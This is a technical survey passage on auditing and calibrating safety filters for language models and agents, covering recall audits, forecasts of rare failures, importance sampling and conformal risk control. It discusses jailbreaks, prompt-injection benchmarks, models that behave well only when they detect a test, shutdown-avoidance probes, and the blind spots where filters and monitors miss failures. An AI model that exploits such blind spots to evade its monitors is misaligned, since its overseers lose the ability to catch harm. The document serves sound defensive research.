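Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's guarantees assume that reviewers label every output correctly. They relax this assumption only for the upper limit on misses calculated from a random sample of unflagged outputs. If reviewers recognise at least a share s of the unsafe outputs they read, dividing the limit by s keeps it valid. For example, if s is 80% and reviewers find no misses in 33,000 labelled outputs, the limit rises from 90 misses to about 112, and guaranteed recall falls from 50% to about 44%.

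The value used for s has to be a known lower bound. A team could estimate it by mixing known unsafe outputs into the reviewers' queue, but these need to be as hard to recognise as the ones the predictor misses. If the reviewers and the predictor both overlook the same kind of output, such as a disguised answer, s may be close to zero for that kind, and the audit would miss those outputs however many the reviewers read.

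Safe outputs that reviewers wrongly call unsafe can make the limit too high to be useful, though it remains valid. If reviewers wrongly mark one safe output in 1,000, a sample of 33,000 will contain about 33 apparent misses. The limit rises to about 1,300 misses, and guaranteed recall falls to 6%. A second, more careful review of those 33 outputs would correct most of these errors with little extra work. A judge with a false positive rate of 0.5% would produce about 165 apparent misses, which people would have to check in the same way.

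Besides a minimum for s, a guarantee on recall requires either a limit on how often reviewers mark safe outputs as unsafe or careful second reviews of the outputs they mark unsafe. False "unsafe" labels among the flagged outputs raise the estimated recall because they make the filter appear to have caught more failures than it did.

### Fixing the plan before seeing the labels

The guarantees are valid only if the team fixes the predictor, the threshold and the sampling plan before anyone looks at the audit labels. Suppose an audit of 33,000 unflagged outputs finds one miss, with a score just below the threshold. The team lowers the threshold to catch it, finds no misses left in the sample, and claims a recall of at least 50%. If the log contained 95 misses, recall would be just under 50%, and the original audit would wrongly guarantee 50% about 4% of the time. A team that always lowered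 the threshold to catch a single miss would wrongly guarantee it about 17% of the time, assuming the lower threshold catches few of the other misses.

Continuing to label until the result looks good causes a similar problem. A team that may want to continue can plan for it by splitting the 5% chance of error between two stages. In the running example, it would label 41,000 unflagged outputs and claim 50% recall if it found no misses. Otherwise, it would continue to 61,000 and make the claim if it had found only one miss in total. If there are really 10 misses, this plan lets the team make the claim almost nine times in ten, compared with about seven times in ten for a single sample of 33,000.

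The team can also audit several thresholds at once if it lists them beforehand. Dividing the 5% among ten thresholds requires about 1.8 times as many labels for each. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show how to avoid these extra labels when the team has also fixed the largest number of misses it will accept. The team starts with the lowest threshold, which flags the most outputs, moves up until one fails the test, and uses the last one that passed. Each test can use the full 5% because raising the threshold can only add misses, so the team chooses wrongly only if the first threshold that allows too many misses passes its test.

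A written plan should specify the version of the predictor, the threshold, the definition of an unsafe output and the period the log covers. It should also give the score bands, each output's chance of selection, the number of labels, the stopping rule and the procedure for checking apparent misses. The team can still experiment on other labelled data before the audit.

If the filter fails the audit, the team should study the misses and train on them, since real misses are among the most useful training examples it can get. Those labels then become part of the training data, so the retrained filter needs a new audit with a fresh random sample.

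## Forecasting failures at deployment scale

A recall audit covers outputs that a system has already produced, but the recall a filter needs depends on how many unsafe outputs the system will produce in wide use. Suppose a developer expects a billion prompts and can accept 10 unsafe answers reaching users. A filter with 90% recall is enough if the model would give 100 unsafe answers to those prompts, but 10,000 unsafe answers would require 99.9% recall.

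A test of 1,000 prompts can't distinguish these two cases, because even in the worse one there is only a 1% chance that any of the answers is unsafe. By the rule of three, a test with no failures rules out only rates above about 0.3%, or three million unsafe answers per billion.

Jones and colleagues measure how likely each prompt is to cause a failure, which gives them more information from the same prompts than checking whether each one caused a failure on a single try. A prompt that draws an unsafe answer once in 1,000 tries will usually pass an ordinary test, but it is far more dangerous than one that does so once in a billion tries. How quickly this risk rises among the worst test prompts gives some indication of how risky the worst prompts in a much larger set will be.

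### Extending the line

The method has four steps, with all logarithms to base e:

1. For each of m test prompts, estimate p, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). This stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line, so any score converts back to a valid probability.
3. Take the ten highest scores. The share of prompts that score at least as high as the j-th of them is about j/m. Write S(ψ) for this share and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, by least squares.
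4. To forecast the riskiest 1 in n prompts, find where the line reaches a share of 1/n. This happens at ψ = −(log n + b)/a, which converts back to p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. The largest values of many distributions approach one of three standard shapes, and for one of them, the Gumbel distribution, log S is nearly straight in the upper tail. Jones and colleagues expect this shape by analogy with scaling laws, in which a model's log loss falls as a power of training compute. Like training, drawing more prompts and keeping the riskiest is a kind of optimisation. The analogy is an intuition rather than a proof, so the case for the method depends mostly on how accurate its forecasts are.

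Suppose the 1-in-1,000 prompt elicits the behaviour with probability 0.001, a score of −1.93, and the fitted slope a is −4. The 1-in-100,000 prompt is 100 times rarer, so log S is lower by log 100, or 4.61. The score therefore rises by 4.61/4 = 1.15, from −1.93 to −0.78. This gives a forecast probability of about 11%, so increasing the number of prompts 100 times raises the highest risk by a factor of more than 100.

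The forecast is sensitive to the slope, which ten scores don't determine very precisely. Even if the tail is exactly straight, the best possible estimate of the slope from them has a standard error of about a third. The table starts from the same 1-in-1,000 prompt.

| Slope | 1-in-10,000 prompt | 1-in-100,000 prompt | 1-in-1,000,000 prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4.1% | 23% | 50% |
| −4 | 2.1% | 11% | 29% |
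| −5 | 1.3% | 6% | 18% |

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities. The first is the highest p among n prompts. The second is the share of prompts with p above some threshold, which matters if the concern is prompts that reliably cause failures. The third is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each prompt once, which is 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ).

The most useful quantity for a filter is the expected number of failures, Σpᵢ, which is closely related to the third quantity. If the line with slope −4 held for all prompts, the average p would be about one in 95,000, and a billion prompts would produce about 10,500 unsafe answers. Letting no more than 10 through would then require a recall of about 99.9%. With slopes of −3 and −5, the expected number would be about 18,000 and 7,600 respectively, so it is less sensitive to the slope than the forecast for the 1-in-100,000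 prompt. About nine tenths of the unsafe answers would come from the riskiest 0.1% of prompts, so the filter mainly has to work on answers to those prompts. A test of 1,000 prompts contains about one of them.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues' main test covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each one, they had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful write 100,000 prompts meant to draw out information about it. They discarded any prompt that already contained the key word of the answer. They then used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to make forecasts for two Claude models and their base versions, and compared the forecasts with results on much larger sets of prompts.

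Most of these tests measured how likely the model was to output one fixed sentence, or the key word within it, because a single pass through the model gives that probability exactly. The comparison method, a log-normal forecast, fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table shows average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

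| Forecast | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a risk threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure in 10,000 to 500,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The method's forecasts of the highest risk were usually fairly good, with 72% within a factor of ten. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the remaining forecasts must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. An average error of 1.7 is a factor of 50, which seems too large for setting a filter's recall. With 1,000 test prompts, the errors fell to between 1.2 and 1.5. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind, and the line produced them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

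A model can give the same dangerous information in many wordings, so a fixed sentence is a poor stand-in for harm. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They drew at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained the key word anywhere. Forecasts of the highest risk were off by a factor of 1.5 (0.17 orders of magnitude), while using the highest risk in the test set as the forecast was off by a factor of three. In some cases, no test prompt elicited the behaviour more than half the time, but a later prompt did. The method predicted such a prompt in 75% of these cases. They don't report how often it predicted one when none appeared.

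These results are much better, but the task was easier. The larger sets had at most 10,000 prompts, and many of the probabilities were high enough to measure with 100 answers. In the worked case, 100 answers to the 1-in-1,000 prompt would contain no failure 90% of the time, leaving no tail to fit.

Jones and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet 107 two-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying model weights elsewhere. They measured how often it picked the misaligned option under 100,000 different system prompts, the standing instructions developers give a model. For questions where no system prompt in the test set made the misaligned option the more likely choice, the forecast of that option's highest probability was off by 0.19 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.28 for the log-normal method. They caution that answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect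 behaviour in open-ended use.

In all these tests, the larger set was at most about 1,000 times the size of the test set. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues think their forecasts could extend that far, since this takes only a little more extrapolation on a log-log plot. That seems optimistic, because errors generally grew as the forecasts extended further, even within the range they tested. They also give no uncertainty estimates, though a developer could get rough ones by repeating the fit on random subsets of the test prompts.

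### Why forecasts are usually too high, and when they are too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, work out where the errors come from. Let M be the number of test prompts, N the number in use, and q(y) the score that a share e^(−y) of prompts exceeds. The forecast minus the highest score that actually occurs is then

q′(log M)ξ + C − G + remainder.

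The first term is random error from the ten test scores and from random sampling in deployment. The distribution of ξ depends only on the number of scores used to fit the line and on the ratio N/M. The average of ξ is positive for almost any realistic choice of these. It is 0.79 when N is 10 times M, 1.53 at 100 times and 2.26 at 1,000 times.

This bias comes largely from how the method fits the line. The regression treats the scores as known, although they are the noisy variable. This makes the slope too shallow on average, so the line reaches any given rarity at too high a score. In the worked case, q′ is 1/4. If 11% were the true value for the 1-in-100,000 prompt, Schwarzer and Niekum's figures imply that the average forecast score would correspond to about 27%. Over-prediction also fits Jones and colleagues' finding that only a third of their forecasts were too low.

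C is the effect of curvature. The forecast is too high if high scores get rarer faster than the straight line implies, and too low if they get rarer more slowly. As the test grows, the remainder becomes negligible for smooth tails, but it can stay large when scores have a hard upper limit or a very heavy tail.

G is the most serious term for safety. It applies when a rare, high-risk kind of prompt appears in use but not in the test. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 uses a jailbreak that works 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none of them, while 100,000 prompts in use would contain about 10. In the worked case, a correct forecast for the ordinary prompts would be about one unsafe answer per 100,000. The jailbreak would add about nine, so the forecast would be about ten times too low, and the test scores would not show the error.

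Forecasts on real data err in both directions. Schwarzer and Niekum scored conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, on properties such as answer length and toxicity, then used samples of 5,000 conversations to forecast the highest score among 50,000. The average error, in units of q′, ranged from 0.66 too low to 2.46 too high, so a developer can't correct every forecast by subtracting a standard amount.

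### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. They fine-tune the model to reduce the squared difference between the forecast and actual scores. This alone often made the model more predictable by making it worse, so they block any part of an update that would raise the risk on a prompt.

In the first experiment, Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, had a secret password in its instructions, and users tried to extract it. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks optimised by computer, and the rest were weaker attacks designed by hand. A test set of 44 prompts therefore usually contained no optimised attacks, while a larger set of 891 usually contained at least one.

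On passwords the model hadn't trained on, the method cut the squared error for the riskiest prompt about 60-fold. Ordinary fine-tuning against leaks, rescaling the forecasts, and combining the two each cut it less than 20-fold. The method and ordinary fine-tuning both cut the worst leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, but the method changed the model's behaviour on ordinary chats far less. On the larger Qwen3-8B, with only three runs, the improvement was just 1.4-fold because the original forecasts were already better.

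In the second experiment, a simulated agent learns to cross an 8-by-8 grid. Most layouts have no traps, but about one in 650 is full of them. The risk score is regret, the gap between the agent's expected return and the best possible return. The new method cut the squared forecast error 14-fold, about the same as ordinary fine-tuning (15-fold). After the forecasts were rescaled, the reduction was 52-fold for the new method and 26-fold for fine-tuning. The agent's worst regret also fell to less than a third of its original value.

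Both experiments show that training can remove a known cause of under-prediction. However, the training data already included optimised attacks and trap-filled layouts, and only the passwords and the particular layouts were new at test time. A developer who already has examples of a rare failure can add them to the test set or train against them directly. The experiments provide no evidence about the harder problem of a rare failure that nobody has collected examples of.

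### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

These forecasts all require the probability that each test prompt causes a failure, and measuring a small probability takes many samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how often ordinary tests miss such failures. They gave five models 313 harmful requests without a jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but at least one of 10,000 randomly sampled answers was harmful for 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

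To avoid drawing so many answers, they use importance sampling with an unsafe version of the same model. They create it by adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, which makes refusals less likely. The estimated failure probability for a prompt is

(1/k) Σ hᵢ p(xᵢ)/u(xᵢ),

where k is the number of answers drawn from the unsafe version, hᵢ is 1 if a judge calls answer xᵢ harmful and 0 if not, and p(xᵢ) and u(xᵢ) are the probabilities of that answer under the real and unsafe versions. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely from the unsafe version, it counts as a thousandth of a failure.

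A very unsafe version can waste most of its samples, because it may write harmful answers that the real model would almost never give, and those answers get tiny weights. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the two versions' word probabilities, or let the unsafe version write only the start of an answer. They tune these settings on a tenth of the requests.

Angell and colleagues' estimates matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. But direct sampling with 10,000 answers is unreliable at that level, since it would find no harmful answer 37% of the time. The comparison also excluded requests for which direct sampling found no harmful answer. The estimates for much rarer failures, some as low as five in a trillion, are therefore largely unchecked.

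A precise estimate for one prompt may also be inaccurate for similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the most harmful rewording raised Qwen2.5-7B's failure probability from 0.02% to 45%. Developers therefore need estimates for many wordings, which makes efficient sampling more useful.

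Angell and colleagues then used the estimates from 30% of the rewordings to forecast the highest risk in the other 70%. If F(t) is the share of prompts with a failure probability of at most t, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds t is 1 − F(t)ⁿ. The forecasts were close to the actual results, but the test was easy because the split was random and almost every original request had rewordings in both groups. The forecast group was also only about twice as large as the group used to make the forecast.

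### Searching for failures or extrapolating from activations

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study the simpler problem of how often a small language model, given random text, chooses a particular next token (a word or part of a word). They used models with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random text. To measure the true frequencies, they ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of text, then picked target tokens that appeared between once in a billion and once in 100,000 runs. They gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs, too few for random sampling to find most targets even once.

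Two of the methods use importance sampling over inputs instead of answers, searching for text that makes the target token more likely. One treats each position in the text separately, while the other changes one token at a time and can find combinations of tokens that work together. The first did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones, where interactions between tokens probably matter more.

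The other two methods, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, can work without finding any input that produces the target. The better one records the model's final activations on random text and splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, turning tens of thousands of real runs into billions of artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the target. The simpler one fits a normal distribution to how far the target token's score falls below the leading token's.

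Both importance sampling methods were more accurate than both extrapolation methods, and the method that used a normal distribution was barely better than guessing the same value for every token. All these results somewhat overstate how accurate the methods would be in practice, because Wu and Hilton rescaled each method's estimates using the true probabilities of other tokens, which a developer trying to forecast an unseen failure wouldn't have.

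Extrapolation may still be worth pursuing for failures that no search can find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function whose outputs look random. Finding an input that produces a particular output is practically impossible, but estimating that output's probability is easy if all outputs are about equally likely. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* applies the same reasoning to a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test. Testers may never find an input that fools the model, but its activations might show that it has a small chance of making a mistake.

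The same article illustrates the approach with a catastrophe that requires 20 internal features to be active at once, each with probability 1/100. The chance of catastrophe is 10⁻⁴⁰ if the features are independent and 1/100 if they always occur together, so the estimate depends on how they are related. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that its methods had not yet beaten importance sampling.

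### What each method assumes about unseen failures

None of these methods can do without an assumption about failures that the tester hasn't observed.

| Method | Assumption about unseen failures | Where it would go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line forecast | The riskiest prompts in use continue the line through the ten riskiest in the test | A rare jailbreak that the test doesn't contain |
| Training for predictable failures | Rare failures in use resemble those in the training data | A kind of failure that nobody has collected |
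| Sampling from an unsafe version | The unsafe version often gives the kinds of harmful answer that the real model gives, and the judge recognises them | A disguised harmful answer that removing refusals doesn't make more common |
| Importance sampling over inputs | The search reaches the inputs that cause most failures | A failure that only a secret phrase triggers |
| Activation extrapolation | Activations on ordinary inputs show how often dangerous combinations occur | Features that become active together only on dangerous inputs |

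Importance sampling can give too low an estimate here, as it can with simulated agents, even with some of the real model blended in. If the unsafe version gives one kind of harmful answer only once in a million samples, a run of 500 will almost certainly miss it.

A developer can combine the methods by measuring each prompt's risk with an unsafe version and then fitting the straight line to the results. This is more realistic than measuring the probability of one fixed sentence, but the forecast depends on both assumptions.

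The forecasts are also reliable only if the test prompts come from the same mix as the prompts sent after release. That mix changes as attackers replace prompts that have stopped working and ordinary users find new uses for a model. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure risk on live prompts after release and updating the fitted line as the data grow. This would correct for an unrepresentative test set, and a longer log would eventually include some of the rare kinds of prompt that a small test misses. However, the updated forecasts would account for a new attack only after some users had tried it.

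## Setting a threshold with a guaranteed miss rate

A developer may conclude from a forecast that missing 1% of unsafe outputs is acceptable, and then need a threshold that keeps the miss rate within that limit on future outputs. Conformal risk control is a statistical method for choosing the threshold from labelled examples. It bounds the expected error rate on new cases, however inaccurate the predictor's scores are, but a filter with a poor predictor flags far more safe outputs.

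### From labelled cases to a threshold

Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, use the method for agents that operate a phone. A model called the Guardian scores each action the agent proposes, such as a tap or a typed message. The agent carries out low-scoring actions on its own, and a second model decides whether to abort the others, reconsider them or ask the user. The threshold τ comes from four steps:

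1. Collect a calibration set of n proposed actions that played no part in training the Guardian, and label each one as harmful or harmless.
2. Define the loss Lᵢ(τ) as 1 if action i is harmful and scores at most τ, so that the agent would execute it, and 0 otherwise. This loss is monotone, because raising τ can increase it but never reduce it.
3. Calculate the corrected average loss, (L₁(τ) + … + Lₙ(τ) + 1)/(n + 1).
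4. Choose the largest τ for which the corrected average is at most the target α.

With 1,000 calibration actions and a target of 1%, the losses can sum to at most nine, so the developer sets the threshold as high as possible without letting the agent execute a tenth harmful action.

The extra 1 stands for the next action, whose label nobody knows. Suppose the developer knew it and chose the largest threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 actions was at most α. If the next action is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, its expected loss at that threshold is also at most α. Assuming the largest possible loss for the next action gives a threshold that is the same or lower, and a lower threshold never lets more harm through.

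This argument assumes that calibration cases and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from the same source satisfy this assumption.

### Harm per output or share of harm missed

CORA bounds the share of all proposed actions that are both harmful and executed. With a 1% target, if the agent executes only half the proposed actions, up to 2% of those it executes could be harmful. Feng and colleagues claim more than this bound supports when they describe a 1% target as ensuring that at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful.

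A bound on harm per output can be useful when failures are common. Singh, Happi and colleagues (2026), in *BOKBO*, studied a robot arm that samples several candidate movements and executes the best one, even if all of them are unsafe. The arm used excessive force or violated safety in some other way in 8.6% of decisions, so a 5% bound required it to refuse some movements. With a learned failure predictor as the score, the arm acted in 78% of cases and its median violation rate was 2.7%. Its task success rate was 70%, compared with 68% without refusals.

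For rare failures, the same kind of bound is nearly useless. In the running example, one output in 10,000 is unsafe, so a filter that blocks nothing has a harm rate of 0.01% and meets a 1% target. The developer could lower the target to 0.001%, which would require the filter to catch 90% of the unsafe outputs. But the correction alone would then require 99,999 random calibration outputs, of which only about 10 would be unsafe.

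It's better to bound the miss rate directly by calibrating on unsafe outputs alone. With N of them, k of which the filter misses, the condition becomes

(k + 1)/(N + 1) ≤ α.

Even with no misses, the left side is 1/(N + 1), so this is the smallest miss rate the method can guarantee without flagging everything. A 1% target needs at least 99 unsafe examples. Safe examples can't replace them, but are needed to measure the false positive rate.

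*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) gives the ranking argument behind this limit. If N + 1 scores are exchangeable and there are no ties, the newest is equally likely to have any rank. The chance that a new unsafe case scores below all N earlier ones is therefore 1/(N + 1).

In this method, a person watches a robot's trial runs and stops any that becomes unsafe. The robot's state at that moment is called an error state, and the warning system sounds an alarm whenever the robot's state comes within a set distance of a known error state. To set the distance, the method treats each error state in turn as if it were new and measures how far it is from the others. This uses the same examples for the detector and its calibration, which matters when there are only about 25 of them. With 25, the lowest miss rate the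 method can guarantee is 1/26, or 3.8%.

Feldman and colleagues used the system to predict from camera images when a quadcopter would fail to fly through a gate. They also had a second quadcopter controller switch to a backup mode when its planned path entered the suspected unsafe region. They report that this improved safety in 30 real flights across six navigation tasks. The guarantee holds for any measure of distance between states, but a poor choice of measure makes the suspected region larger and causes more false alarms.

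A filter can also meet a guarantee on the overall miss rate while missing every case of one kind of harm. If help with weapons makes up 0.5% of unsafe outputs, for example, a filter could miss all of it and still meet a 1% target. Calibrating separately for each kind of harm solves this, but requires at least 99 unsafe examples of each. Singh and colleagues calibrated separately for each of their robot's ten tasks, which requires at least 19 decisions per task for their 5% bound on harm per decision. On the worst task, the share of random data splits in which the robot stayed within that bound rose from 71% to 93%.

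### An average guarantee or a stated probability

Conformal risk control bounds the average miss rate across random draws of the calibration set, so any one filter can exceed the bound. If many developers each collected their own 99 unsafe examples and set their threshold at the lowest score among them, their filters' miss rates would average about 1%. For continuous scores, each filter's true miss rate follows a Beta distribution, which here gives a 37% chance of exceeding 1% and a 5% chance of exceeding 3%.

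More examples reduce the spread of the true miss rate without changing its average. With 999 unsafe examples and the same target, the developer can accept nine misses and so sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest score. The true miss rate still exceeds 1% almost half the time, but it exceeds about 1.6% only 5% of the time. The threshold also depends much less on a single example with an unusually low score.

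An average guarantee allows some splits to exceed the target, which is one reason Singh and colleagues' 5% bound held in only 86% of their splits. They also claim the bound in their theorem for the actions the robot executes, but their calibration limits violations per decision. The robot executed 78% of decisions, so a 5% rate per decision could be as high as 6.4% among executed actions.

In Learn Then Test (Angelopoulos et al., 2021), the developer lists candidate thresholds and, for each, tests the hypothesis that its miss rate is above α. The developer certifies a candidate only if the data would be very unlikely under that hypothesis. After a correction for testing several candidates, the chance that any certified candidate has a miss rate above α is at most a stated δ. The method doesn't need a monotone loss, so it can also choose between whole configurations that have no natural order.

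The test for a miss rate can use the same exact binomial limit that gave the rule of three for audits. The developer can certify a threshold that misses none of N unsafe examples if (1 − α)ᴺ is at most δ. The table compares the minimum number of unsafe examples needed for each guarantee.

| Target miss rate | Guaranteed on average | Guaranteed with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
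| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

The last column assumes that the developer tests the thresholds in order from the lowest, so each test can use the full 5%. Splitting the 5% equally among 20 thresholds instead would raise the number of examples needed for a 1% miss rate from 299 to 597. The stronger guarantee seems worth the extra examples for an important filter, since the developer will deploy one threshold, not the average of many.

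The choice of test can matter even more than the choice of guarantee. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) compares three upper limits on error rates. It uses the name conformal risk control for guarantees that hold with a stated probability. Hoeffding's limit assumes losses vary as much as possible, Bernstein's uses their measured variance, and a betting method accumulates evidence one case at a time. In 716 combinations of language model, dataset, score and target, Hoeffding's limit certified 51 at strict targets, Bernstein's certified 72, and the betting method certified 80.

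The differences are much larger for rare misses. Under Kotte's formulas, certifying a 1% miss rate with 90% confidence after seeing no misses requires about 15,000 unsafe examples with Hoeffding's limit, 700 with Bernstein's and at least 460 with betting. The exact binomial limit requires 230. It doesn't always apply to Kotte's tasks, which include extracting names from text, where an answer can be partly right. But a filter either misses an unsafe output or catches it, so a developer can use the binomial limit and has no reason to use the looser ones.

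Kotte also proves a limit on how many outputs any filter can release. Let μ be the error rate before filtering, α the target among released outputs, and p the share released. Even if every withheld output is wrong, μ can be at most αp + (1 − p), so the filter must withhold at least

(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of all outputs. For a model that makes 24% errors in extracting names, a 10% target means withholding at least 15.6% of outputs. The limit applies only when μ is above α.

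In the running example, cutting the unsafe share from 0.01% to 0.001% requires withholding at least 90 of a million outputs. The filter with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags 10,089 to achieve about the same result. Kotte attributes part of any such excess to the score ordering the cases poorly. When failures are rare, that part is nearly all of the excess, and no statistical bound can reduce it.

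### Certifying a judge that gives no score

Many hosted language models return only a verdict, so the developer has no threshold to adjust. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the judge's instructions instead. Its first method, CPS, has a language model write 20 candidate prompts using training data. CPS then applies Learn Then Test to each prompt on separate certification data and picks the certified prompt that lets through the most harmless inputs.

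CPS can't certify anything if all 20 prompts are poor. The second method, CRISP, uses the certification results to write better prompts, which would normally invalidate the guarantee because the prompts could be fitted to the certification data. CRISP avoids this by limiting the information the search receives. It first calculates a limit on the miss rate from training data and rejects the prompt if that limit is too high. Otherwise, it checks the limit against the certification data. If the data support the limit, CRISP reveals only that they do. If they don't, it reveals a rounded estimate, which uses up part of a fixed budget. The search ends when the budget is gone.

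Jawad and colleagues tested both methods on two collections of prompt injections, with two judges and three target miss rates. CRISP found a certifiable prompt in all 12 settings, and CPS found one in eight. Every certified prompt met its target on the test data. They also repeated CRISP on 50 random splits of one collection, with a target miss rate of 20% and 90% confidence. It certified a prompt in 49 splits. All 49 prompts met the target, and the average miss rate was 9%.

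The target miss rates in these experiments ranged from 10% to 30%, far above what a filter for severe harms would need. The larger prompt-injection collection had 903 malicious examples for certification. With 20 candidates and 90% confidence, even if a CPS prompt caught all 903, the lowest miss rate that could be certified would be about 0.6%. For the smaller collection, with 149 malicious examples, it would be about 3.5%.

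False alarms were a bigger problem. At the 10% target, the best certified prompt on the larger collection missed 6% of attacks but blocked 16% of harmless inputs. At that rate, the running example would produce about 160,000 false alarms per million outputs, although ordinary traffic probably contains easier cases. Such a judge could still screen outputs before a stricter check, but the guarantee would then have to cover misses by both stages together.

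### Agents that act in many steps

An agent gets many chances to cause harm in one run, so a low miss rate per action may not be enough. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) analyses filters that check each action before the agent carries it out. If the filter misses a share r of violating actions, the chance that a run of H steps contains an executed violation is at most Hr. To keep the expected share of unsafe runs to at most δ, the developer calibrates the per-step miss rate to δ/H.

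A 5% target over 50 steps requires a per-step miss rate of 0.1%. Because of the 1/(N + 1) limit, calibrating to that rate takes at least 999 violating actions. With fewer, the calibration rule blocks every action.

The requirement is strict because it allows for an agent that attempts a violation at every step. For such an agent, a 0.1% miss rate gives 4.9% unsafe runs if the misses are independent, so the bound has little slack. Most agents attempt violations far less often. If an agent averaged one attempt in ten runs, a filter that missed half of them would also keep unsafe runs to 5%. But the developer would have to know the attempt rate and be confident that the filter wouldn't change it.

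Ray checked the calibration with a simulated judge whose scores for harmless and violating actions came from normal distributions with the same spread and means 2.5 standard deviations apart. With a target of 5% unsafe runs, 4.9% of the 20-step runs were unsafe. To meet that target, the judge can miss only 0.25% of violations per step. At that threshold it would block about 62% of harmless actions, even though its AUROC is about 0.96.

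We can instead treat each whole run as one calibration case. The loss is 1 if any violating action in the run scores below the threshold, so only the lowest-scoring violation matters. This removes the factor of H, and 19 runs are enough for a 5% target. But it brings back the earlier problem, because it bounds unsafe runs as a share of all runs. If one run in 10,000 contains a violation, a filter that blocks nothing meets the target.

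The developer could instead calibrate only on runs that contain a violation. By the same ranking argument, 19 such runs would support a 5% bound on the share of unsafe runs in which the filter misses at least one violation, and 99 would support a 1% bound. This looks like the most practical option for long runs, but it requires future unsafe runs as a whole to resemble the calibration runs, including in how many violations each contains.

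Tests with real judges show that small calibration sets cannot support low target miss rates. Ray tested 23 judges on text from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using assistants, with 97 harmless user requests and 35 attackers' goals. Each calibration used half of the attackers' goals, at most 18. The lowest target that 18 examples can support is 1/19, or 5.3%, so at a 5% target every judge blocked everything. At 10%, Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the attackers' goals but blocked 78% of the harmless requests. These tests covered single instructions, and a guarantee for a run of many steps would have been harder to achieve.

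Ray also tested filters on a small agent, using fixed thresholds instead of calibrated ones. One filter cut successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 runs, but it blocked 78% of the agent's actions and reduced task success from 25% to 18%. A lighter filter blocked 12% of actions and cut successful attacks to 30, a reduction that wasn't statistically significant.

In a separate comparison of 389 matched pairs of runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the stricter filter, but 5 succeeded only with it, after a blocked action led the agent to act differently. Ray proves that logs recorded without a filter can't fully predict this behaviour. Two agents could have identical logs, yet after a blocked action one might stop while the other tried a new violation. Violations collected without the filter may therefore differ from those that occur when it is in use, so developers should also calibrate on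 runs with a filter on.

### When the calibration examples differ from future failures

The number of unsafe examples matters only if future unsafe outputs resemble them. Suppose a developer calibrates a filter for a 1% miss rate using 999 unsafe texts written by a language model. If 30% of real failures are of a kind the model never wrote, and the filter misses half of those, the true miss rate is about 16%. Generating another 10,000 texts in the same way would make the calibration more precise but leave the true miss rate at about 16%.

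As with training data, a random test split can't reveal this problem. Jawad and colleagues got some of their examples for leaks of confidential system prompts from an automated attack tool. The test cases came from the same mixture, so the low miss rate on them is weak evidence of how many real leaks the filter would miss. If the filter also caught all of 59 randomly collected real failures, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence that it misses less than 5% of failures from that source. But if a judge flagged those failures first, the guarantee covers only the kinds of failure that the judge can recognise.

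Clustered examples make a calibration set look larger than it is. The earlier log with one repeated jailbreak had 100 unsafe outputs but at most 41 distinct failures. If the developer counts every output, the smallest miss rate they can guarantee appears to be 1/101, or about 1%. For a new jailbreak, it is closer to 1/42, or 2.4%. The developer can correct the count by keeping one randomly chosen example from each cluster, but the guarantee then applies to new clusters, not to all outputs. Feldman and colleagues avoid a similar problem by using only the first unsafe state in each run. Feng and colleagues split their calibration data into blocks of consecutive actions, which reduces the dependence between blocks but may not remove it.

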